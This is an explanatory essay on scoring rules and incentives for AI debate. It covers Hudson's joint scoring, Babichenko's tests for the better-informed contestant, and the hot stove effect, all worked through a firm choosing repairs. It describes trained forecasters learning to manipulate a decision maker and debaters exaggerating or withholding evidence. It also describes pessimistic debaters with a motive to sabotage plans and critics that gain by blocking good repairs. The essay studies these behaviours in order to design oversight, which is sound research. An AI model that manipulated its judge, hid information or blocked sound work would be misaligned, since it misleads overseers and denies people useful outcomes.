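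They also prove that the judge must give every plan some chance of being picked if experts are to do strictly best by reporting their own beliefs. If two experts disagree only about a plan that the judge will certainly not pick, any given report has the same expected score for both, so they can't each do strictly best by reporting their own belief. The experts don't need to know each plan's chance in advance, as long as they believe that the judge won't rule out any plan.

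The scheme makes the rewards very noisy. Suppose the judge picks plan B with probability 0.99 and plan A with probability 0.01. An honest debater expects a total Brier score of 1.10, the same as if the judge tossed a fair coin. But the standard deviation is 5.5, compared with 0.6 for the coin, because the firm multiplies the score for plan A by 100 on the rare occasions when it carries out that plan.

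Consider a debater who claims that plan A has a 0.95 chance of working when the true chance is 0.6. The lie lowers its score by an average of 0.245 per debate, but over 100 such debates there is a 37% chance that the firm never tries plan A. If the firm does try it, the repair will probably work, and the debater will score 99.5 instead of the 68 it would have earned by being honest. The lie lowers its score only if plan A fails, in which case it scores −80.5 instead of 28. Training could therefore take thousands of debates to show that lying lowers the average score. Hudson notes more generally that arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of training data.

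If an organiser pays real money, the worst-case loss grows without limit as the probability of choosing any one action approaches zero. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that passes this risk to a third party. Insurance can't help the firm, because its problem is a noisy training signal.

The judge must also carry out bad plans when the draw selects them. Trying plan A once in 100 cases lowers the firm's average chance of success by only 0.001. But the rule covers every plan, including any that could do serious damage, such as a third repair that could wipe the firm's order records. If the draw selects that repair, the judge will want to draw again. Debaters who expect this can forecast anything about the repair, because they know the firm will never test it.

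Learning agents do respond to these incentives in simple settings. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated agents that forecast whether each of two urns is of a good or a bad type. Every agent gets a private clue and revises the previous agent's forecasts. A decision maker then picks an urn and learns only that urn's type. When the decision maker picked at random and divided the scores, the agents quickly learned to report accurately, and the group learned as efficiently as a single agent that saw all the clues. When the decision maker always picked the urn with the better forecast, the agents learned to manipulate it, although the decisions were often surprisingly good anyway. So bad incentives don't always ruin decisions, at least when there are only two urns and the agents can't argue.

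### Scoring the debaters against each other

Hudson's joint scoring rule lets the judge always pick the plan that looks best. Each debater receives its own score for the chosen plan minus its rival's score for the same plan:

debater A's reward = s(A's forecast) − s(B's forecast)

Here s is any symmetric, strictly proper rule, such as the log score. With more than two forecasters, each one's reward is its own score minus the average of the others' scores. The rewards always add up to zero.

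This removes the attraction of predictable plans, because trying a plan that is easy to predict raises both debaters' scores by the same amount and leaves the difference between them unchanged. Hudson pairs this scoring with a decision rule called optimistic-max. The judge believes the most favourable forecast anyone has made for each plan, then picks the plan with the highest such forecast.

The table applies the scheme to Othman and Sandholm's example, using the log score. The better plan has a 0.5 chance and the worse one 0.25. The debaters are honest except where stated.

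| What the debaters report | Plan chosen | Debater A expects | Debater B expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | Better | 0 | 0 |
| Debater A gives the better plan 0.2 | Better | −0.22 | 0.22 |
| Both give the better plan 0.2 | Worse | 0 | 0 |
| Debater A gives the worse plan 0.6 | Worse | −0.25 | 0.25 |

In the third row, the debaters have misled the judge together, but the arrangement isn't stable. If either debater told the truth about the better plan instead, the judge would pick that plan, and that debater could expect to gain 0.22 at the other's expense.

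Hudson proves that this works in general, as long as every debater knows the true chances. Whichever plan the judge picks, no forecast for it can score better on average than the true chances. A debater who reports the true chances for every plan can therefore expect a reward of at least zero. Since the rewards add up to zero, every debater must expect exactly zero in equilibrium.

Suppose a debater gives some plan a higher chance of success than the best plan really has. The judge will then pick an overrated plan. Another debater can state that plan's true chance without changing the choice, since the judge uses only the highest forecast. That debater would then expect a score above zero, so this can't be an equilibrium. Suppose instead that a debater underrates the best plan. Another debater can state the plan's true chance, and the judge will pick it because no other forecast is higher.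 The truthful debater again expects a score above zero. In every equilibrium, then, the judge picks the best plan and all forecasts for it are honest.

Optimistic-max discourages exaggeration because a debater who gives a plan a 0.95 chance gets it chosen, and the claim is then tested against the outcome. If plan A's true chance is 0.6 and the rival says so, a debater who claims 0.95 expects to lose 0.56. If the firm instead used the loser's claim only as a baseline, a debater could make the same claim for its rejected plan at no risk. Optimism also defeats the rich trader in Garrabrant's example, who kept an agent from taking $10 by betting that taking it would turn out badly. One honest forecast in favour of the $10 would be enough to get it chosen.

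A further theorem shows that zero-sum scoring is the only symmetric way to get this result. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are very unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them in. The 2025 version widens the formula slightly by letting the firm add to a debater's reward any amount that depends only on the other debaters' forecasts. The theorem doesn't cover asymmetric rules, such as giving an expert a share in the project.

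The method can also handle long lists of plans. The judge can split the list in half, ask for forecasts about each half, keep the better half and repeat. A firm with 100 possible repairs would need seven rounds. Hudson shows that a single comparison can be enough if one forecaster first predicts which plan will win, and the judge then compares that plan with all the others together.

### What the debaters may still say about the rejected plan

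The guarantee of honesty covers only the best plan. Forecasts for the rejected plan don't count toward the reward, so the debaters have no reason to lie about that plan but little reason to be accurate. The competition does rule out extreme lies. Suppose debater B gives plan A a 0.1 chance when the truth is 0.6. Debater A can claim 0.71 for plan A, just enough to beat plan B's 0.7 and get plan A chosen. Debater A then expects to gain 0.72, because 0.71 is too high but much closer to the truth than 0.1.

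With the firm's numbers and the log score, this threat keeps forecasts for plan A between about 0.49 and 0.7. The limits are looser when the rejected plan is much worse than the chosen one. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the debaters could forecast anything from about 0.08 to 0.5 for the worse plan. Forecasts this loose may be good enough for picking a plan, but they are a poor substitute for the missing result.

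Hudson explains why a developer might want reliable predictions even for actions that aren't carried out. Suppose an AI system proposes many actions, and the developer wants to train it on how good each one is. Only one can be carried out, so the developer has to rely on predictions for the rest, and unreliable predictions would make the training unreliable.

In theory, a judge can make debaters honest about every plan by picking a plan they disagree about whenever there is one. But if the forecasts contain even slight errors, the debaters will disagree about every plan, and the judge's choice will have nothing to do with which plan is best.

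A more practical option is for the judge to pick at random among acceptable plans only. It might choose plan B nine times in ten and plan A otherwise, but never the repair that could wipe the order records. Chen and colleagues' scheme would require the judge to give that repair some chance as well. Hudson proves that, under mild conditions on how the judge sets the odds, debaters in equilibrium are honest about every plan that has a chance of being picked. The judge then picks each plan exactly as often as it would if it knew the truth.

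Since nobody gains from shifting the odds that a plan is picked, the firm doesn't have to divide scores by those odds, which would create enormous rewards for rare plans. But debaters have little incentive to be honest about a plan that is rarely tried. A debater who believes plan A has a 0.6 chance of working but reports 0.5 expects to lose 0.02 if the judge picks plan A. If the judge picks it one time in ten, the expected loss is only 0.002 overall.

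### The experiment with eight actions

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring on small neural networks. The environment has eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight context variables. A randomly initialised network determines the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with randomly generated preferences favours the actions that look best, but gives every action some chance of being chosen. Where two forecasts differ, it uses the more optimistic one.

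Hudson trains the forecasters on the log score and lets the training process take into account how each forecast changes the decision maker's choice, which makes manipulation easy to learn. Without any countermeasure, the forecaster learned to manipulate. Its forecasts for the actions the decision maker chose became the most accurate in the experiment, while its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision maker's results stopped improving. The problem is self-reinforcing, because the worse a forecast is, the more the forecaster gains by getting the decision maker to avoid that action, and the less often training corrects the forecast.

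Hudson tried two kinds of zero-sum training. The first sets the model against an identical copy of itself. The difference in their scores is always zero, but training treats the copy's score as fixed, so the model still learns to improve its own. The second uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two different forecasts from one model. With both methods, accuracy rose for all actions and the decision maker's results kept improving.

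A second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the incentive to manipulate. The dropout version corrected the models faster, and they ended up more accurate and more useful to the decision maker. Hudson suggests this is because the decision maker tried a wider range of actions during training. The findings held when Hudson replaced the log score with the Brier score, averaged the forecasts instead of taking the more optimistic one, or used more than two forecasters.

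This is good evidence that the incentives can shape what a network learns. But it doesn't test debate, because the forecasters produce only probabilities and the decision maker follows a formula that doesn't take arguments into account.

### When one debater knows more

The proof assumes that all the debaters know the true chances. Suppose instead that they agree on 0.7 for plan B, but only debater A knows that plan A's chance is 0.6. Debater B thinks it is 0.3. If debater A is honest, the judge picks plan B, and debater A gains nothing from what it knows because both debaters gave the same forecast for that plan. If debater A claims 0.71 for plan A, the judge picks plan A, and the firm ends up with the worse repair. Debater A still expects to gain 0.16, because 0.71 is closer than 0.3 to the true chance.

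A debate might fix this, because debater A could present its evidence and debater B could then correct its forecast. But debater A profits from its knowledge only while debater B lacks it, so debater A has a reason to withhold it. The firm could remove that motive by collecting the forecasts before the debate starts, but the forecasts would then not reflect anything the debaters learn from each other.

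Hudson thinks the assumption is less of a worry when both forecasters are part of the same model, and notes that the dropout experiment didn't lead to dishonesty even though the forecasts differed. But dropout makes the forecasts differ at random, whereas the forecaster in the example benefits from exaggerating because it has a fact that it knows the other has missed.

The same assumption, that all forecasters know the same things, explains how a zero-sum rule can work despite Oesterheld and Conitzer's ban on letting experts profit from failure. When two debaters make the same forecast, each scores zero whether or not the plan works. When they disagree, the more pessimistic one profits from failure. For example, if debater A gives plan B a 0.6 chance of working and debater B gives it 0.7, debater A loses 0.15 if it works and gains 0.29 if it fails. The two results don't conflict, because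 the ban assumes generic information and Hudson's forecasters share all their information. But if debater A knows something about plan A that debater B doesn't, profiting from failure becomes a problem again.

Disagreement also matters if the debaters can interfere with the plan. In the comments on *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, a post about Hudson's paper, a reader asks whether forecasters might try to make the world less predictable. The reply is that this would hurt all of them equally, so the effect would cancel out. That is true if their forecasts match, but if they differ, the more pessimistic debater again has a motive to sabotage the plan.

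Later work has refined what counts as an honest forecast. For example, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes between scoring rules that reward correctly predicting what is observed after an action and those that reward correctly predicting what the action would cause.

### What is left for the judge to do

Under optimistic-max, if debater A gives plan A a 0.95 chance of success and debater B convincingly shows that it will fail, the judge must still act on the 0.95. This never happens in equilibrium, because neither debater exaggerates. But early in training the debaters will be far from equilibrium, and a judge who has heard a good refutation won't want to ignore it. Hudson acknowledges that a decision maker may be unwilling to discard half the information when forecasts conflict.

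With exactly two debaters, the judge can average their forecasts instead, and the theorem still holds if the judge's preferences meet a standard consistency condition. The proof requires that one honest debater can get the best plan chosen, which may not be possible with three. Suppose two debaters give plan A a 0.6 chance of success and plan B a 0.05 chance. The third can't get plan B chosen even by claiming 0 for plan A and 1 for plan B, because the averages are then 0.40 and 0.37. The judge can also choose a debater at random and follow its forecasts. None of these rules lets the judge weigh the debaters' arguments, and Hudson's proofs don't cover a judge who does.

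The debaters must also have no other reason to care which plan wins. Della Penna counts Hudson's scores among the rules that could reward honest advice, but they penalize small lies only slightly. Debater A only has to raise its claim for plan A from 0.6 to 0.71 to beat plan B. If debater B is honest, this lie lowers debater A's log score by 0.03 on average. If the firm also pays a bonus of more than 0.03 for winning the verdict, debater A will exaggerate. The firm could outweigh the bonus with larger accuracy scores, but the closer the two plans are, the smaller the lie debater A needs and the smaller the penalty for it.

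### Giving the two debaters different jobs

A simpler scheme can achieve much of the same result. One AI system recommends a plan, the firm carries it out, and the system receives a share of the result, which gives it an incentive to recommend the best plan. A second system forecasts whether the plan will work, and the firm rewards it using an ordinary proper scoring rule. Because the second system has no influence over the choice, it can't steer the firm towards a plan that is easy to predict. The firm gets an honest recommendation and an honest forecast, even if the two systems know different things.

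However, the second system must not influence the decision. If it can argue before the first system makes its recommendation, it has an incentive to argue for whichever plan is easiest to predict. The scheme also doesn't combine the two systems' information.

Hudson's main argument for joint scoring is that, unlike paying in shares, it doesn't require anyone to put a value on outcomes to pay the forecasters. Values are often hard to specify, and the outcome might change what the decision maker wants or make it impossible to report honestly how things went. But joint scoring requires the judge to compare whole forecasts, and weighing everything that might happen under each plan can be harder than rating the one thing that did happen. It could also tempt forecasters to look for plans with forecasts that merely look good to the judge.

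For the firm, a result is either a success or a failure, so rewarding one system with shares is easy and joint scoring adds little. Joint scoring would be more useful for decisions with many kinds of consequences that the judge can compare but not quantify. Two debaters are also least likely to have the same information about those decisions.

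## Identifying the better-informed debater without seeing the rejected plan

If the firm could find out which of two debaters knows more, the judge could give that debater's claims more weight. Economists have studied this problem for forecasters, and the results for a single forecaster are discouraging. *On Comparison Of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) describes earlier work showing that someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass the usual test of a forecaster (does it rain on 70% of the days given a 70% chance?) by randomizing their forecasts in a carefully chosen way. Alvaro Sandroni later proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that a true expert is sure to pass.

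Comparing two forecasters is easier. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that the impossibility disappears when one of the two knows the true odds. The test favors the forecaster who gave the actual events the higher probability. If one debater gives plan B a 0.7 chance of success and the other gives it 0.6, each success multiplies the evidence for the more confident debater by 7/6, and each failure multiplies it by 3/4. Over many cases, either the test identifies the forecaster who knows the odds, or the other forecaster's predictions were nearly as good.

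But these comparisons need both experts to put a probability on the same event. If a debater recommends plan A and the firm carries out plan B, the firm will see nothing that the debater predicted. Babichenko asks whether an observer can still work out who knows more.

### A decision-maker and an adviser

In Babichenko's model, two contestants face a long series of decisions while an observer watches. The decision-maker picks an action and carries it out. The adviser also names an action, but the observer sees its outcome only if the decision-maker picked the same one. Babichenko has a government and its opposition in mind. One contestant knows everything the other knows and more, and the extra knowledge sometimes changes which action is best. The observer sees both choices and the outcome of the decision-maker's, and eventually has to name the better-informed contestant. Both contestants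 care only about being named.

The observer uses a scoring test, which gives each record (two choices and one result) a number and averages these numbers. The observer names the decision-maker if the average is positive, the adviser if it is negative, and whichever of them the rules specify in advance if it is zero. Babichenko shows that a test must have essentially this form if it depends only on how often each kind of record occurs and always names a contestant who wins both on the odd-numbered decisions alone and on the even-numbered decisions alone.

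These results are theorems, and nobody has tried the tests on AI debates. For the firm, the equivalent would be a long run of repairs in which one debater's choice always goes ahead and the other only advises. This is more like an AI agent working under a critic than a debate before a judge. The model has no judge, and the contestants communicate only through their choices, so they can't present evidence. The assumption about motives fits AI training better than it fits governments, since a debater trained only to pass the test has no other reason to care how the repair turns out.

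The assumption that one side knows more is harder to satisfy in practice. When one model plays both sides, as Irving and colleagues suggested and Kenton and colleagues arranged in 2026, neither debater is better informed, so there is none for a test to identify. One debater may be better informed if the firm pits two different models against each other or gives one of them documents that the other lacks. Even then, each may know something the other doesn't, which the theoretical model rules out.

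### Why sincere choices give nothing away

Babichenko shows with an example that if both contestants ignore the test and name the action they think best, it may be impossible to tell from the records who knows more. In the example, a safe plan is always worth 2. A risky plan is worth 3 if it works and 1 if it fails, so it is the better choice when its chance of working is above one half. Each row of the table covers a third of the decisions.

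| Decision-maker picks | Adviser recommends | Risky plan's chance of working, if the adviser knows more | The same chance, if the decision-maker knows more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0% | 40% |
| Safe | Risky | 80% | 40% |
| Risky | Risky | 80% | 80% |

If the adviser knows more, the decision-maker can't tell the top row from the middle one. The chance looks like 40% to her in both, so she chooses the safe plan. If the decision-maker knows more, the adviser can't tell the middle row from the bottom one. The chance looks like 60% to him in both, so he recommends the risky plan.

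The decision-maker carries out the risky plan only in the bottom row, where it works 80% of the time no matter who knows more, so the records are the same in both situations. But in the middle row, following the adviser would gain 0.6 per decision if he knows more and lose 0.2 if he knows less.

### A test based on matching

Babichenko's Theorem 1 says that a scoring test can identify the better-informed contestant if both are trying to win and they choose at the same time. The decision-maker picks a plan to carry out, and the adviser names a plan. With two plans, the score is the result of the decision-maker's plan if the choices match, and minus that result if they differ. With n plans, the penalty for differing is the result divided by n − 1, because matching is harder. Results must be positive. The decision-maker wins if the average score is zero or higher, so she tries to pick the plan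 the adviser names, while he tries to name a different one.

Let e1 and e2 be the expected results of the two plans, and let x be the probability that the decision-maker picks plan 1. If the adviser names plan 1, her expected score is

x × e1 − (1 − x) × e2

If he names plan 2, her expected score is the negative of this. An adviser who knows all three numbers can make her expected score negative unless the expression is zero, which requires x = e2/(e1 + e2). To avoid a negative expected score, she has to pick the better plan less often than the worse one.

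To get these odds right, she needs to know what the adviser knows. Suppose one plan is worth 9 and the other 1, and only the adviser knows which is which. The decision-maker should pick plan 1 one time in ten if it is the good plan and nine times in ten if it is the bad one, but she has to use the same odds in both cases. The adviser can always name the worse plan, and her score then averages −4 whatever odds she uses.

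If the decision-maker knows everything the adviser knows, she can work out the odds that he can't exploit. Her average is then at least zero, even if she doesn't use her extra knowledge, so the observer names her as the better-informed debater.

Contestants who try to game the test are easier to tell apart than sincere ones, but their choices no longer indicate which plan is better. In the example, the adviser shows how much he knows by recommending the worse plan every time.

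The theorem holds even if every decision is different, as the questions in a series of debates would be. For a series of T decisions, Babichenko's test identifies the decision-maker as better informed if her total score is at least −T^(3/4). The chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero as T grows. If the adviser knows more, the proof requires T to be at least 16/δ⁴, where δ is the average amount per decision that he can be sure of winning. That is 256 decisions if δ is 0.5, and 160,000 if it is 0.1.

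The test also requires debaters who are free to choose the same plan. If the firm assigns them opposite plans, their plans never match, and the adviser wins every time. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 "open debate" wouldn't be enough, because only one debater chooses. They suggest future work on letting both choose freely.

### The better plan one time in ten

Now suppose everybody knows which plan is worth 9 and which is worth 1. These are the decision-maker's scores:

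| | Adviser names the better plan | Adviser names the worse plan |
|---|---|---|
| She picks the better plan | 9 | −9 |
| She picks the worse plan | −1 | 1 |

Nothing is uncertain here, and the firm wants her to pick the better plan every time. But if she did, the adviser would always name the worse plan, and she would lose 9 per decision. She can avoid a negative score only by picking the better plan one time in ten. The firm then gets 1.8 on average, compared with 9 if she always picked the better plan and 5 if she tossed a coin. However much the better plan is worth, the firm's average stays below 2, because she picks that plan with probability 1/(K + 1) when it is worth K.

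Part of the damage comes from the scale the firm uses to measure results. If it added 1,000 to every result before computing the score, the plans would count as 1,009 and 1,001, and she would pick the better one 49.8% of the time. Each decision would then move the score up or down by about 1,000, but an adviser who alone knew which plan was better would still gain only 4 per decision on average. Detecting that gain would take far more decisions.

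The loss is also smaller when the plans are nearly equal. If a repair that works counts as 2 and one that fails counts as 1, the decision-maker picks plan B 48% of the time. The firm's success rate is about 65%, compared with 70% if it always chose plan B.

Theorem 2 shows that, with two plans and simultaneous choices, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed contestant and guarantee the decision-maker more than half of the most value she could achieve. Half is a low standard, since choosing between the plans by coin toss also guarantees it.

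The proof starts by requiring that neither contestant has an advantage when both know the same things, and that the decision-maker's behaviour depends on which plan is better. With two plans, a score can meet both requirements only if it makes her choose at random. Babichenko then considers a safe plan worth k and a risky plan worth k³ if it works and 1 if it fails.

Say k is 100. If the risky plan has a 1% chance of working, it is worth about 10,000 on average, so the firm wants her to take the risk. If it has no chance, it is worth 1, and the firm wants her to play safe. But her expected score changes only in proportion to the chance of success, so her behaviour can hardly change between 0% and 1%. If she takes the risk at least half the time when the chance is 1%, she will play safe at most about half the time when there is no chance.

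### When one side answers the other

In most debates, one side answers the other. For example, the critic in the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues reads the other side's solution before writing its critique. The matching test fails in such debates because an adviser who hears the decision-maker's choice can always name the other plan, and so win without knowing anything about either. If the adviser speaks first, the decision-maker can always name the same plan.

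According to Theorem 3, no other scoring test works either, even if there are only two plans and the same decision recurs. A working test can't let the second speaker win just by reacting to the first. Babichenko shows that the second speaker can always hold the score to zero without knowing anything, so ties must go to the first speaker.

But the first speaker must still lose when it knows less. So if it names plan A, for example, the score would have to be zero exactly when one particular plan is better, and favour the second speaker otherwise. Suppose each plan either works or fails. Plan A is better if cases where only A would work are more common than cases where only B would. That comparison depends on both plans' results, but each record contains only one, so no score can meet this condition.

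The theorem depends on when the debaters choose their plans, not on when they argue. The firm could have both debaters submit sealed choices and then argue in turns. Irving and colleagues suggest simultaneous moves so that neither side gains from its place in the order. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* uses simultaneous turns because of earlier evidence that judges favour the second speaker. Kenton and colleagues had found in 2024 that the order made no significant difference to judges' accuracy.

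But sealed choices would defeat much of the purpose of the debate. If the decision-maker has to stick to her sealed choice, the arguments come too late to improve it. If she can change it after hearing the adviser, her final choice can respond to his advice, so Theorem 3 applies again.

### One safe plan and one risky plan

Many decisions are between making a change and leaving things as they are. If everyone knows what the safe plan is worth and the adviser speaks first, a scoring test works. Let c be the safe plan's value and u the risky plan's result. The score is zero whenever the decision-maker picks the safe plan. If she picks the risky plan, the score is c − u if the adviser recommended it and u − c if he advised against it. In both cases, it measures how much worse his advice was than the alternative. An average score of zero counts in the adviser's favor.

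If the adviser knows more, he can keep the decision-maker's expected score at or below zero by giving his best advice every time. If she knows more, she can get a positive expected score by picking the risky plan only when she sees that his advice is wrong.

This test also leads to bad decisions. In the earlier example, when the decision-maker knows more and the adviser recommends the risky plan, she carries it out if its chance of working is really 40%, to prove him wrong. If the chance is 80%, his advice is good, but she plays safe to avoid proving him right. The firm gets 1.93 per decision on average, compared with 2.2 if she always chose the better plan and 2 if it never took a risk.

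Even here, no scoring test works if the decision-maker speaks first. She can protect herself by always choosing the safe plan, which also keeps the firm from learning about risky plans. The adviser may know that a risky plan would have done better, but he can't prove it. So the firm could test two AI systems if one recommends whether to make a change and the other then decides, but not if an AI agent decides first and a critic comments afterwards.

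An adviser can also avoid being tested. *Reputation without a Control Group* (Lashkery and Lukyanov, 2026) models an adviser who warns that a project will be difficult. If a worker uses the standard method, everyone learns whether the warning was right. An expensive, more intensive method succeeds either way, so it usually doesn't reveal whether the project was difficult. In the paper's equilibrium, an adviser whose warning has just proved correct withholds the next project. Practical knowledge of the standard method then lapses, so the next worker chooses the intensive method, and the adviser's reputation is safe for a time. A critic whose warnings make the firm take extra precautions would be hard to test for the same reason.

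### Ways around the conflict

Babichenko describes several changes to the model that would remove the conflict between ranking the contestants and making good decisions. The observer could apply the matching test only at decisions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which Theorem 2 doesn't rule out because it covers only tests that treat every decision alike. To encourage good choices at the other decisions, the observer commits to ignoring the test with a small probability ε and, in that case, being more likely to name the decision-maker the better the results of those other decisions. The observer then identifies the better-informed contestant with probability at least 1 − ε, and the average result approaches the best the decision-maker can achieve.

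Out of 10,000 decisions, 100 would be tests. With plans worth 9 and 1, the firm would lose 7.2 per test, or only about 0.07 per decision on average. But completing 256 tests would take 65,536 decisions. The firm would also have to carry out repairs that the decision-maker knew were worse, and the contestants would still have to choose simultaneously.

That last condition matters. A further result shows that no reasonable test can identify who knows more if the decision-maker speaks first and always makes her best choice. The adviser's extra knowledge might concern only the risky plans the decision-maker rejects. An adviser who knew nothing could then behave the same way and leave the same record.

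A debate could more easily use forecasts. Both debaters predict the result of the plan that the decision-maker picks, or of each plan if they don't know which one that will be. The observer then names the debater with the smaller average squared error as the better informed. This works because both debaters are now predicting the same events, as in the older research on comparing experts.

Forecasts can separate the two situations that looked identical when the contestants only made choices. If the decision-maker knows more, she gives the risky plan an 80% chance of working whenever she carries it out, while the adviser gives it 60%. His expected squared error is 0.04 larger than hers. If the adviser knows more, both say 80%, and their errors are the same. His advantage lies entirely in knowing which of the rejected plans would have worked, and a forecast for the chosen plan can't reveal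 that. Ties must therefore go to the adviser for the test to give the right answer in both situations.

The firm could ask both debaters for forecasts on both plans before the debate. The forecasts would have to be private, since a debater that saw its rival's numbers could copy them and force a tie. Babichenko notes that shrewd politicians often prefer to discuss the consequences of policies that nobody tried, which this test would not reward.

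The contest can still distort the choice of plan, because each debater benefits most if the firm carries out the plan on which its forecast has the biggest lead over the other's. Babichenko again solves this by reserving a small probability for rewarding good results. In a debate, that reward would have to go to both debaters, since both influence the judge. If each debater has information the other lacks, the contest shows only which of them predicts better for the plans that the firm carries out.

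Alternatively, the debaters could take turns making the decisions, and the observer could pick the one whose decisions turn out better. Each debater would then do best by choosing as well as it can, so the test would no longer conflict with good decisions. For each repair, the firm could toss a coin to decide which debater's plan to carry out. If one debater's plans work 70% of the time and the other's 60%, about 120 repairs each would be enough to rank them correctly 95% of the time.

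The judge's verdicts can't replace the coin toss, because a debater that mostly wins debates about easy repairs would then look better than an equally good rival that mostly wins debates about hard ones. But tossing a coin means ignoring the judge, so the firm might do it only for repairs where a poor choice would cost little.

Babichenko's model also assumes that everyone sees each result immediately. Babichenko expects that delays would make the better-informed contestant harder to identify, but leaves the question to future work. If the firm waited 90 days for each result before starting the next repair, the 240 repairs in the coin-toss comparison would take 59 years, so it would have to do many of them at once.

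## Why wrongly rejected plans are never corrected

A firm that runs many debates can learn how well a type of plan tends to work only if it carries out plans of that type. If the judge accepts a bad type of plan, the firm sees it fail and the judge can stop accepting it. But if the judge rejects a good type, the firm never sees that it would have worked, so the mistake persists over many rounds.

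### Four tries of a good repair

Suppose the firm looks after many delivery systems, and debaters often propose replacing the scheduling software. This repair works 70% of the time, but nobody knows that. The firm tries it four times and permanently drops it if it works at most once. The chance of no successes is 0.3⁴, or 0.0081, and the chance of exactly one is 4 × 0.7 × 0.3³, or 0.0756. The firm therefore has about an 8.4% chance of permanently dropping a repair that usually works.

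When the firm wrongly rejects a repair, that repair's recorded success rate averages 23%. The figure stays that low because the firm never tries the repair again. If the firm falls back on a repair that works half the time, it gets 20 fewer successes in every 100 repairs than the rejected one would have given, and it doesn't know this.

A repair that works only 30% of the time has a 35% chance of passing the same test, so at first the firm keeps bad repairs more often than it drops good ones. But it then goes on using the bad repairs and sees them fail. If the firm repeats the test on each new batch of four, only 4% of these repairs pass three times in a row. Repeating the test also gives good repairs more chances to fail by bad luck. After eight batches, the firm will have dropped about half of the repairs that work 70% of the time. Judging each repair on its whole record would protect the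 good ones still in use, but it would not bring back those already dropped.

A judge can have good reason to drop the repair. If the judge starts by considering every success rate equally likely and then sees one success in four tries, the correct estimate for the next try is 1/3. A different repair that works half the time is then the better choice, at least for the next case.

This bias also appears if the firm tries a repair less often after poor results instead of dropping it completely, as Denrell (2024) shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. In his example, an option's payoffs have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A learner samples the option twice, then takes ten more samples if the average so far is positive but only one more if it is negative. The learner's final average has an expected value of −0.141 and is below the true mean of zero 58.7% of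 the time.

Good and bad first impressions are equally likely here, but later samples correct the good ones more. After a first average of +1, ten more samples lower the expected overall average to 1/6. After a first average of −1, the single extra sample raises it only to −2/3. The resulting downward bias is proportional to the noise in the payoffs, and it disappears in the long run if the learner keeps sampling.

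Better reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem. Denrell shows that learners who update their beliefs perfectly are right on average. But if they sample more when their first impression is good, most still end up with estimates that are too low, at least when payoffs and prior beliefs follow normal distributions. A few high estimates balance out the many low ones, so a firm with a single judge is more likely to have one whose estimate is too low.

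### People and networks that learn only from what they try

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after a cat that jumps on a hot stove and afterwards won't jump even on a cold one (Fujikawa, *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*). They offer it as an explanation of why people and organisations seem averse to risk and resistant to change. People and organisations may have no such preference. If they repeat what has worked and avoid what hasn't, they will choose risky and unfamiliar options less often, because those are the most likely to give misleadingly bad results at first.

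Fazio, Eiser and Shook tested this in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (2004) with a computer game about beans. In their first experiment, 88 students saw 36 kinds of bean three times each and decided whether to eat them. Good beans added 10 units of energy and bad ones took 10 away. The students saw a bean's effect only if they ate it. They ate fewer bad beans as the game went on, while the share of good beans they ate stayed the same. Afterwards, they correctly classified 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones.

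In a second experiment, with 208 students, Fazio and colleagues found that the missing results caused the gap between good and bad beans. The gap vanished among students who were told what each rejected bean would have done. These students had just as much opportunity to dwell on the bad beans, so greater attention to bad outcomes doesn't explain the gap. Whether the game was about gaining points or avoiding losses made no difference. However, even the students who saw every result tended to classify unfamiliar beans as bad. A judge with complete records might also be too wary of new types of plan.

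The same thing happens in a system without emotions. In *Connectionist Simulation of Attitude Learning* (2003), Eiser, Fazio and colleagues trained a small neural network on the bean game. With feedback on every bean, it classified all 18 good and all 18 bad beans correctly. With feedback only on the beans it ate, it correctly classified an average of 17.5 bad beans but only 12.6 good ones.

In another version, each rejection counted as weak evidence that the bean was bad, whether or not it was. The network then gave even lower ratings to the beans it avoided. Training a judge to agree with its own past verdicts would have a similar effect, since every rejection would count as correct.

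Eiser and colleagues could close the gap by making a modified network more likely to eat beans it had rated as bad. But to get ten complete runs, they had to discard nine in which the network ran out of energy early, compared with none when it was less likely to eat those beans.

### When one option is to do nothing

The problem is worst when the alternative to a plan is doing nothing. A firm that chooses between two repairs learns something about the one it tries, but if it rejects the only proposed repair, the system keeps failing as before and the firm learns nothing new. For much the same reason, Babichenko's decision-maker could protect her reputation by always choosing the safe plan.

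Suppose one debater, the proposer, suggests a repair and the other, the critic, argues against it. Under the zero-sum outcome reward, the critic gains when an accepted repair fails, but both debaters get zero when the judge rejects a repair, because there is no result to score. The critic therefore does better by blocking good repairs and letting bad ones through. The proposer's incentives are better, since it gains from acceptance only when its repair is more likely to work than not.

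Judging the critic by its record instead creates another problem, because a result can prove the critic wrong only if the judge rejected its objection. Suppose two critics each object to 100 repairs that would all have worked. The first persuades the judge 50 times and the second 90 times. The firm sees 50 mistakes by the first critic and only 10 by the second, although the second blocked 40 more good repairs. Training on visible mistakes would therefore reward the critic for being persuasive, whether or not its objections were sound.

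The judge becomes too cautious if the firm corrects it only when an accepted plan fails. Suppose debaters propose 1,000 repairs with chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 1. The firm gains as much from a success as it loses from a failure, and the judge can estimate the chances accurately. The judge should accept every repair with a chance above 0.5. The table shows what happens if it raises that threshold.

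| Lowest chance the judge accepts | Repairs accepted | Successes | Failures | Failure rate | Successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 375 | 125 | 25% | 250 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 180 | 20 | 10% | 160 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 49 | 1 | 2.5% | 48 |

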